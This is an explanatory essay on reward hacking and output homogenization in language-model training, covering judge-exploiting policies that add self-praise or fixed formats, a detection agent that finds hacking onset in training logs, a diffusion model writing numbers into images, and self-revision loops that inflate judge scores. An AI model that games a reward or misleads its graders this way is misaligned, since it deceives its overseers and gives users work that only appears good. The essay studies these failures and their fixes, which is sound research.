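The policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers tended to have it early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task initially discouraged it. But once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the policy had trouble producing it. Even when directly asked, it managed the format only 66% of the time.

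This suggests that a policy trained on a writing judge's scores will first exploit the biases closest to real merit. Vivid images are common in good poems, so a judge that slightly overvalues them may lead a policy to overuse them long before it rewards anything absurd. However, the evidence is limited to six cases of hacking in one small model.

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, an LLM that searches the training logs without being told about the bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and then narrows down when the change began. Its best version identified the onset to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed three of them. Self-praise may be visible in a single answer, but a gradual increase in how often a word appears is easier to see across hundreds of answers.

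### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same weaknesses to exploit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time, with the same reduced list used for all the answers being compared. The method is weaker when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward tidy organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the paper also tests removing similar criteria together.

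Without dropout, an eight-billion-weight model's gold score on science questions peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training. With dropout, which removed half the criteria at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4% late in training. Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than letting the dropout run continue, but finding the peak requires a second judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

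*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria to the rubric in a planned order. In its method, RcRL, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of drafts on one criterion at a time, and a draft's reward is the share of rivals it beats. Every 100 steps, a new criterion receives half of the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked at about that point, while performance on that criterion kept improving.

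Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred RcRL's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently chosen RcRL's story 70.5% of the time, they would have all agreed on only about 38%, so they seem to have shared some standard. This is some of the better evidence that training against a model's own judgement can please human readers.

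It doesn't show that the curriculum is what prevented hacking, because the annotators did not compare RcRL with a model trained on a fixed rubric. GPT-5.2 did, and its verdicts on one fiction benchmark allow a comparison of the method's parts:

| Training method | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate marks | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric with random dropout, separate marks | 65.7% |
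| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% |
| Curriculum, separate marks | 55.7% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparison (RcRL) | 73.9% |
| RcRL with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

For stories, most of the gain came from pairwise comparison. Separate marks stop being useful once most drafts score near the top, but in a comparison the judge still has to pick a winner. The curriculum's contribution is less certain. On a second writing benchmark, pairwise comparison alone had a win rate of 68.2%, and RcRL had 69.3%. Two of three other orderings of the criteria did worse than pairwise comparison alone, although the curriculum had a higher Elo rating on the benchmark in every order. On health questions, the curriculum with separate marks did nearly as well as the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can mark checkable criteria consistently, so comparisons add little there.

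The KL penalty removed nearly all of RcRL's advantage on the first benchmark. Together with Gao's results, this suggests that the penalty limits improvement as much as it limits hacking.

### What over-optimized writing and pictures look like

Length is the most familiar symptom. The answers in Mahmoud's experiments grew much longer during training and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Rewards can also favor short outputs. When a rubric subtracts points for faults, a shorter story has fewer sentences that could contain them, and Rajendhran and colleagues saw short outputs receive inflated scores. They therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length divided by the requested length, with a minimum value for this multiplier. For example, a 1,000-word story written for a 4,000-word request keeps half its reward.

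Ornament is harder to correct because some readers enjoy it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models could tell ornate prose from nonsense. He started with a plain passage about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera, then added film-noir atmosphere, references to the body and technical jargon. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models gave high literary marks even to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". They still did so with reasoning turned on.

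Heilig first published such a test in August 2025. His later test covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found the same preference. In between, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognize them. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs new phrases. Heilig did not train a policy with these models as judges, but doing so could push the policy towards this kind of prose. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people are so different from the models.

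More advanced over-optimization produces visible defects. The output of Motwani's fixed-rubric models became less varied, repeated phrases more often, and in a few stories contained stray non-English tokens. Readers would call these faults whatever their taste, so they are useful warnings, but a policy can be over-optimized without showing any of them.

Image generators can exploit their judges too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) trained Stable Diffusion against the LAION aesthetic predictor, and the generator's pictures of animals moved towards spare black-and-white line drawings. When the paper instead used a vision model to reward pictures with the right number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture. The second result is clearly hacking, because a user who asks for six tigers wants six animals,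 not a written number. The line drawings are harder to classify, because some viewers may find them beautiful.

### Hacking or honest disagreement

A judge and a reader can give different scores without either being wrong, so a gap between their scores does not prove hacking. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the gap changes during training. A judge that is simply more generous than the reader gives higher scores throughout, but that generosity cannot make one set of scores rise while the other falls. Wahi likewise recommends comparing the gap with its size before training, and reporting the judge's score separately from the independent measure of quality.

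When people disagree about what makes writing good, two judges' scores can diverge simply because their tastes differ. Suppose a judge likes poems best with eight metaphors and a reader likes them best with four. As training raises the number from one to eight, the judge's score keeps rising, while the reader's rises until the fourth metaphor and then falls, just as in Gao's curve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their test, which cannot rule out that the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. They also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

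Human readers with different tastes can help distinguish the two explanations if they compare poems from early and late in training, without knowing which is which, and the developer records who prefers what. If nearly all of them prefer the early poems while the judge scores the late ones higher, the judge is rewarding something these readers do not value. If lovers of ornate verse prefer the late poems and others prefer the early ones, the policy has moved towards one group's taste. That may still be a failure if the developer was targeting the other group, but a more accurate judge of ornate verse would not fix it.

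Editing the poems gives a more specific test. The developer removes the suspected feature, such as a line of self-praise, and has both the judge and the readers score the poem again. If the judge's score falls sharply but no group of readers scores the poem lower, that is strong evidence of hacking. Metaphors are harder to remove without damaging the rest of the poem, so several editors should make the change independently. The developer can also tell readers what the feature is and have them choose again.

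These tests would settle some cases. In Mahmoud's experiment, some readers may have welcomed the trained model's longer answers, but it also made more false claims, which a difference in taste doesn't excuse. Liu's policy misled its graders without doing what users had asked. The nonsense sentences Heilig reports are less clear-cut until people with different tastes have rated them without knowing where they came from.

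## Why outputs grow alike

Training can narrow a model's writing even when the judge makes no mistakes. If a small majority of readers prefers one style of poem, the model may end up writing almost nothing else. Raters' fondness for familiar text can add to the effect, as can tendencies the model had before anyone rated its work.

Outputs can grow alike in three ways. One model may repeat itself, answering ten requests for a story with ten stories about lighthouse keepers. Different models may converge, so that switching to another company's assistant changes little. People who write with models may also produce similar work.

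A model's answers can resemble each other without resembling those of other models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, three base models, trained only to continue text, completed a metaphor for time after the words "Sure! Happy to help." Time was a river in 87% of Llama 3.1's answers and a thief in 85% of OLMo 3's.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in model outputs, cites separate experiments on people who use language models. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model for ideas came up with more similar ones. Padmakumar and He found less variety in essays co-written with preference-trained models than with base models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. A writer who sees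 only her own story could notice that it improved but not that it had become more like other people's.

### How a mild preference takes over

As explained earlier, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model writes plain and ornate poems equally often, and 60 of 100 readers prefer the plain ones. This gives plain poems the same 0.41-point lead as in the earlier 60/40 example. After training, the odds are

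P(plain) / P(ornate) = exp(0.41/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

| β | Odds of a plain poem | Plain / ornate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% / 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% / 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% / 2% |

The judge predicts the readers' choices exactly, and the policy is the best possible under the formula. Yet with β at 0.1, the 40 readers who prefer ornate poems get one only about 2% of the time.

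GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that such a collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better data and longer training would not prevent it. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, which they call common, an output that scores 0.1 points higher than another becomes about 10^43 times as probable, if the two were equally probable before training. Removing the penalty would worsen the collapse, because the best policy would then produce only the highest-scoring outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the collapse that occurs without the penalty as a flaw in the basic reinforcement-learning objective.

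The result also depends on how common each style was at the start. If the reference model writes ornate poems 20% of the time and the judge scores both styles equally, the ornate share stays at 20% whatever the value of β. If 60% of readers prefer the ornate poems, their share rises to only 27% with β at 1, but to 94% with β at 0.1. The two styles are equally common when β is about 0.29. A weak penalty can make a rare style dominant, but that style then crowds out the one that was common.

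The penalty also does little to protect rare styles. If 2% of the reference model's poems are in dialect, a policy that drops all of them moves only 0.02 units of divergence (−log 0.98) from the reference. Dropping half of all poems would move it 0.69. In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, an essay on literary language, Hua and Raley (2026) likewise note that the model is penalized heavily for writing what the reference never writes, but hardly at all for giving up what the reference rarely writes. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction changes the solution, but GX-Chen's team found that variety still depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of rewards and starting probabilities.

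These figures apply to a perfectly trained policy answering one kind of request. Real training usually stops earlier. Users who ask for an ornate poem can still get one, but those who would have liked one and didn't think to ask lose out.

### Familiar answers win ties

The poem example assumes that readers' choices reflect their taste in poetry. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text because it is typical. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To look for this *typicality bias*, Zhang and Yu's team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Both answers in each pair responded to the same question and had the same rating for correctness. The team measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it, and found that raters tended to mark the more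 probable answer as more helpful.

They model the reward as the answer's real merit plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

The bonus raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one, which widens any gap between them. Suppose two endings to a story are equally good, but the reference model writes one 80% of the time. With α and β both at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1 and the common ending's share rises to 94%. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 6 and the odds are 4,096:1.

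The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate of 0.57 shouldn't be used in it directly. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason isn't biased. Helpfulness ratings may also be a poor guide to preferences in fiction, since the mostly expert readers in the study by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno preferred less predictable sentences. If the bias is real, though, collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

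### What a similarity score measures

*Artificial Hivemind* looked for repetition and convergence in answers to real requests. The researchers gathered 26,070 open-ended queries from chatbot conversations, selected 100, and had more than 70 models answer each 50 times. An embedding model turned every answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

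For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers overlapped word for word. Two versions of Qwen, both from the same company, wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared several phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, which is more surprising because they come from different companies.

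Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but such answers, for example a blurb for a new religion and an essay about oxygen, have almost nothing in common. Two answers to the same query share a topic and usually a format, even when people write them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* therefore describes these random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

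Schaeffer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using answers from 43 of the original models. They compared pairs of answers that responded to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, they used an LLM to sort some answers by idea and a clustering algorithm to group a larger set. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 with the LLM's sorting and 0.72 with the algorithm's.

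| Pairs of answers to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, sorted by an LLM | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |

For the figures in the top row, the models used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs in the original study still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter test, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

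The critics found rivers in 90% of the original study's metaphors about time, a larger share than in their own data, and they do not claim that the models' answers are varied. But rivers are one of the oldest images for time, so people might favour them too. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot with paid human writers but could not use it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

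A similarity score also has to match what readers notice. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), 11 people marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. Embedding distance correlated with their majority verdict at about 0.8, and LLM judges at 0.90 to 0.94 when told which differences mattered for the task, such as plot and setting for a story. But on creative writing, embedding distance (0.79) beat two of the three judges, and the annotators agreed with each other less than on any other task. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, so these comparisons between methods are rough.

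### Asking for one word

Single-word answers avoid the dispute over embeddings because they can be compared by exact match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted the matches. For 28 of the prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

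Parikh also compared the census answers with those from studies in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, using the first item each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The clear exception was "country", where 66% of the students named the United States and the models spread their answers across several countries.

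The two groups did somewhat different tasks, and students in one country around 2004 are a narrow sample of people. A broader sample would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

When all the replies are pooled, an answer can be common because one model repeats it or because many models give it. Parikh separated the two by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the winning answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. For example, of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Some models do repeat an answer of their own, as Claude Fable 5 did when it named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs.

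One word contains no information about style or plot, and two models that both name an oak might write very different stories about it. But the word limit does not cause the agreement, since oak's share was still 95% when Parikh let the models reply at any length.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Models seem to become alike mostly before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found, across 100 open-ended queries, that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages raised the average similarity only slightly. Parikh found much the same with one-word answers from open models whose developers had published a copy of the model after each stage. The table shows how often these models' answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

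| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the jump at fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

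Models do not simply repeat common words. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", yet it was only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* tests whether fine-tuning can create a preference. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five subjects to be tested. The model still favoured one image for four of the five subjects. Adding one example that used the favoured image raised its share to between 48% and 92%. When the added example instead compared time to a sandwich or another food, the model did not adopt the image.

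The researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. The model learned an implausible image of time from five to seven copies of one example in a training set of only about a thousand, and real fine-tuning data can contain far more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. When Parikh prompted the OLMo 3.1 32B base model about 200 times for a word, it never produced "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, this was the model's most common answer, at 14%, and later training reduced it to 2%.

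Other researchers place the loss of variety later in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a paper by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, drew answers that all had the same meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families.

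The studies also measure different things. A model can move towards other models' favourite answers while its own answers remain varied, and a question about a fact leaves less room for variety than a request for a metaphor. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, most queries had an average embedding similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, but Schaeffer's team found that answers with different ideas also score about 0.7. The counts of rivers and thieves are better evidence because they do not depend on embedding similarity.

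A base model's preferences also depend on how researchers prompt it. When the opening was plain and had no cheerful assistant phrase, Llama's metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Some base models' pretraining data may also have included chatbot conversations, so their habits may not come only from human writing.

Later training can widen the range of a model's answers as well as narrow it, so a shared base does not determine how much a model will conform. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same base. In the census, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in only seven categories and gave some of the most unusual answers of any model.

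Shared data and judges could explain why models from different companies agree, but the evidence is indirect. Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than expected by chance. *Artificial Hivemind* names shared data sources and machine-written training text as possible causes of convergence across companies but tests neither.

That study also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models and LLM judges matched the average rating less well when the answers were close in quality. Some drop is unavoidable when answers differ so little. But if a judge scores two equally popular answers differently, training on its scores will push a policy towards the higher-scoring one. Companies that use the same judge could push their models in the same direction.

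### Prompts that bring variety back

Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, often does little to vary the outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for every option equally often, and the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, one option was more than a million times as probable as the alternative. Doubling the temperature would only reduce that ratio to about a thousand to one.

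A model that always picks the same option may still be able to describe the whole range. Zhang and colleagues use this in *verbalized sampling*, a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. For a story, the prompt asks for five versions and can also require each to have a probability below 10%. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. It also recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality.

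Much of this evidence relies on embeddings, which can become more varied even when the answers contain few new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 44 to 120. An LLM then labelled the idea in each answer. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the LLM could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. They also did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

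Zhang's test with American states is easier to interpret because there are only 50 possible answers. When asked directly for a state, models kept returning ones such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That is useful for imitating web text, but a storyteller may not want that distribution either.

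Models asked for something unusual often give the same answer. When 44 models in the census were asked to name a fruit, they named four different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. A user who wants real variety may do better to specify what should change, such as the setting or the narrator. Jain and colleagues did this by classifying the request and then asking for the kind of difference that suits it. On open-ended tasks, all five models they tested gave more meaningfully different answers than with a general request for diversity.

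### Rewards that protect variety

A developer can instead change the reward so that users don't have to write special prompts. The simplest approach is to reward variety as well as quality. If seven of eight drafts compare time to a river and one compares it to a loom, the loom draft gets a bonus. Quality must still carry enough weight in the reward, or the policy will learn to get the bonus by writing nonsense.

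DARLING, a method by Tianjian Li and colleagues, trains models on quality and diversity together. Jain's team replaced DARLING's general measure of diversity with their task-specific one. In preliminary experiments, the resulting model gave more meaningfully different answers than models trained with the original DARLING or without a diversity reward. It could also learn to avoid variety where a task called for one answer. LLM judges supplied the new diversity signal, so a policy might learn to exploit it like any other reward.

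GX-Chen's method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, corrects the collapse at its source. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and every answer above it receives an adjusted reward:

r̄(y) = R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Here z is a good answer that the reference model already writes often. The rarer another good answer is, the larger its bonus. When the reference model writes 80% plain and 20% ornate poems, an ornate poem receives β · log 4 more than a plain one, which exactly offsets the plain style's higher starting probability. Each style then makes up half of the output. GX-Chen's team report that the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

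For poems, the result depends on where the threshold falls. If the judge gives every plain poem 0.41 points more than every ornate one, a threshold between the two scores excludes all the ornate poems. With a threshold below both scores, the method splits the output evenly between plain and ornate poems, although readers' preferences were split 60/40.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. As plain poems become more common, each one receives less reward, until each style's share of the poems matches its share of the original reward. If plain poems score 60 points and ornate ones 40 before the division, the best policy writes them in a 60:40 ratio, with no separate penalty to prevent collapse. It is hard to apply this to poems because almost every poem is worded differently, so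 someone must decide which ones count as the same outcome.

Developers can also change the preference data, for example by pairing an unusual good answer as the winner with a common weak one as the loser. Jain and colleagues note that changing preference data or training objectives often increases variety, but that researchers usually measure this by word-level randomness or embeddings. Readers may not notice differences measured this way.

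It is also unclear how much quality declines as outputs become more varied. When Jain's team measured quality with a reward model and variety by vocabulary, more varied outputs had clearly lower quality. The decline nearly vanished for GPT-4o when LLM judges scored quality using a checklist written for each task, but it was larger for the small open models, which often misclassified the request. The reward model may have scored good but unusual answers too low, or the LLM judges may have scored answers too high. Blind ratings by people who wanted a story or a poem would help show which explanation is right.

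### Where uniform answers are better

A question with one right answer should get that answer every time. When Jain's team used general prompts for diversity, models gave about two different answers on average to factual questions of this kind. With the task-specific prompts, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only one. For mathematics problems, the task-specific prompts called for different methods but the same result, and produced two or three methods.

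A single reply can need both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The safe doses and drug interactions should be the same in every answer, but the range of treatments should be broad. Rewarding variety across the whole reply could improve the list of treatments but make the doses wrong.

Creative work can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines collapse as outputs that are more alike than those of a chosen target, and finds that some models' outputs are more varied than the target's. The target could be the range of poems people write or the split in readers' preferences, and it could differ for each user. Someone who always wants plain poems is badly served by a model that writes ornate ones 40% of the time for balance. If the model learns what each reader likes, every reader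 can get a consistent style while the poems across all readers stay varied.

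## What happens when a model keeps revising its own text

A self-critique loop lets a model optimize a text against a judge without changing the model's weights. Readers sometimes prefer the result, depending partly on what the model has to improve and what instructions it gets.

### The steps of the loop

For the harbour poem, a typical loop works like this:

1. The model writes a draft, or the user supplies one.
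2. A second prompt gives the model the role of judge. It receives the poem and a rubric, then writes comments and usually a score.
3. The model returns to the role of author and rewrites the poem to answer the comments.
4. The new version replaces the old one, and the loop goes back to step 2 until it reaches a set number of rounds or meets a stopping rule.

Some loops skip step 2 and just ask the model to improve the text each time. When a judge scores the text, the model writing it revises to raise that score, much as a policy is trained to raise its reward, so reward hacking can occur here too.

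### Essays that pleased the judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge, revising each essay five times. GPT-4 did the same in a second set of runs. The rubric had marks out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, details, style, and the essay overall. Three people with a background in the humanities marked every version by the same rubric. They saw one essay at a time, and nobody marked two versions from the same series.

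The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off well above the raters', which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On every other criterion, the raters either saw no improvement after the first revision or thought the last few versions were worse. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the raters' marks were rising by the end.

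Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because a separate copy of GPT-3.5 marked the essays without seeing the conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human raters'. If the shared weaknesses were the whole cause, this copy should have given inflated marks too. The conversation itself seems to have inflated the marks, perhaps because the judge was marking how well the author had followed its advice.

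The researchers also varied whether the author and judge each received one earlier round of the conversation or three. The gap was clear when both received the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. A judge's access to its own earlier advice can't easily explain this difference, since some judges in the mismatched settings also received three rounds. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the analysis could have missed a moderate gap.

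A judge might also raise its marks because it expects a revision to be better. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market-research reports, tested this by having a model compare two versions without being told which came later. The model still preferred the later one, so expectation can't explain all of the rise in that case.

### Abstracts that stop changing

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far weaker than current models. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the machine-learning conference ICML ten times each, with no judge in the loop. In each round, they gave the model the paper's title and the latest version of its abstract, and asked it to make the abstract clearer and more concise without changing its content.

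The researchers measured each revision by its edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. The average distance between version t and version t + 1 closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923·t) + 0.0070

On this curve, the first revision (t = 0) changes about 6.5% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. The changes keep shrinking toward a floor of 0.7%, where the model only adjusts a hyphen or a phrase here and there.

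Wu and colleagues count an abstract as settled when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. All 50 abstracts settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions, or 1.4 with the sampling temperature at zero. At the normal temperature, the model returned 94% of the abstracts completely unchanged at least once. The tenth revision still altered 44% of the abstracts, so an unchanged copy did not always mean the model had finished. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, also settled quickly.

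The prompt probably helped. It told the model to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrase, whereas Pan's author received new suggestions in every round.

There is much less evidence that the settled abstracts were better. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts and chose the tenth every time. There were no human raters. Gemini's average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5 with the first revision and reached 5.0 by the tenth, although most of the editing happened in the first few rounds. Either some very small edits made a large difference or Gemini scored the final version too highly.

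### Settled text and better text

Wu's team measured when a model stops editing, and Pan's measured what people thought of the edited text, so both results can hold. If the harbour poem loses its one strange, memorable line in the first revision, later revisions can leave it almost unchanged and it can still disappoint its readers.

The effect of repeated revision also depends on how much of a text's quality comes from clarity. An abstract has fixed content, and a good revision mostly makes it easier to follow. A college essay needs a personal voice and details that only the student knows. An editing model can't supply these, and it may flatten the voice or invent details. *HLER* (2026) shows a similar limit in a loop for economics papers. Over two or three rounds, a model reviewer's marks out of 10 rose by 2.1 points for clarity but only 0.3 for novelty.

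How the text changes also depends on the instruction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and ran two kinds of loop for three rounds. In one, the model only polished the paragraph. In the other, it listed the weaknesses a peer reviewer might find and revised to address them. The table gives the share of the original claims that the model took back.

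| Model | Review and revise, round 1 | Review and revise, round 3 | Polish only, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The percentages are rough, because another model counted these retractions and people who checked a separate set of rewrites counted fewer. But the difference between the two loops is too large for that to matter much. In the reviewing loop, paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length as the models added qualifications. A model that has to find weaknesses in every round will probably find some, and adding a caveat is an easy way to answer them when it can't run a new experiment. Wu's loop was a polishing loop, which may be another reason its texts settled so quickly.

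### What human readers think of newer loops

Liao and colleagues also asked people about this style, but they tested single rewrites rather than the loops' output. Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the revised paragraphs 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for effort. Two AI reviewers instead favored GPT-6-astra's revisions for reviewers, scoring them about 1.2 points out of 10 higher. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications from four models' revisions of this kind, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points.

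A loop guided by these reviewers would therefore tend to add caveats that make a paper harder to read, though some of the caution was justified. Two other students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and agreed that 28 of 48 changes to the authors' claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They also agreed that 36 of the 60 added qualifications they checked were redundant.

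Readers responded much better to the system in *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which revises the wording of machine-learning papers but is not allowed to change their results. The system first searches for a rubric whose scores predict how often a paper will be cited. One model then scores the paper by this rubric, another proposes edits, and the process repeats from the best-scoring version so far. Researchers and engineers with a background in machine learning compared 364 originals with their revised versions, without knowing which was which. Three readers judged each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). Revisions received 74% of the individual votes.

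This is good evidence that a revision loop can please expert readers when the task is to present fixed content well. It doesn't show how many rounds were useful, because the readers saw only the original and the final version. Zhao's system can also return to an earlier draft, whereas in Pan's loop every revision replaced the one before. Papers that conference reviewers had clearly rejected levelled off at lower predicted scores than borderline papers, probably because new wording can't repair a weak experiment.

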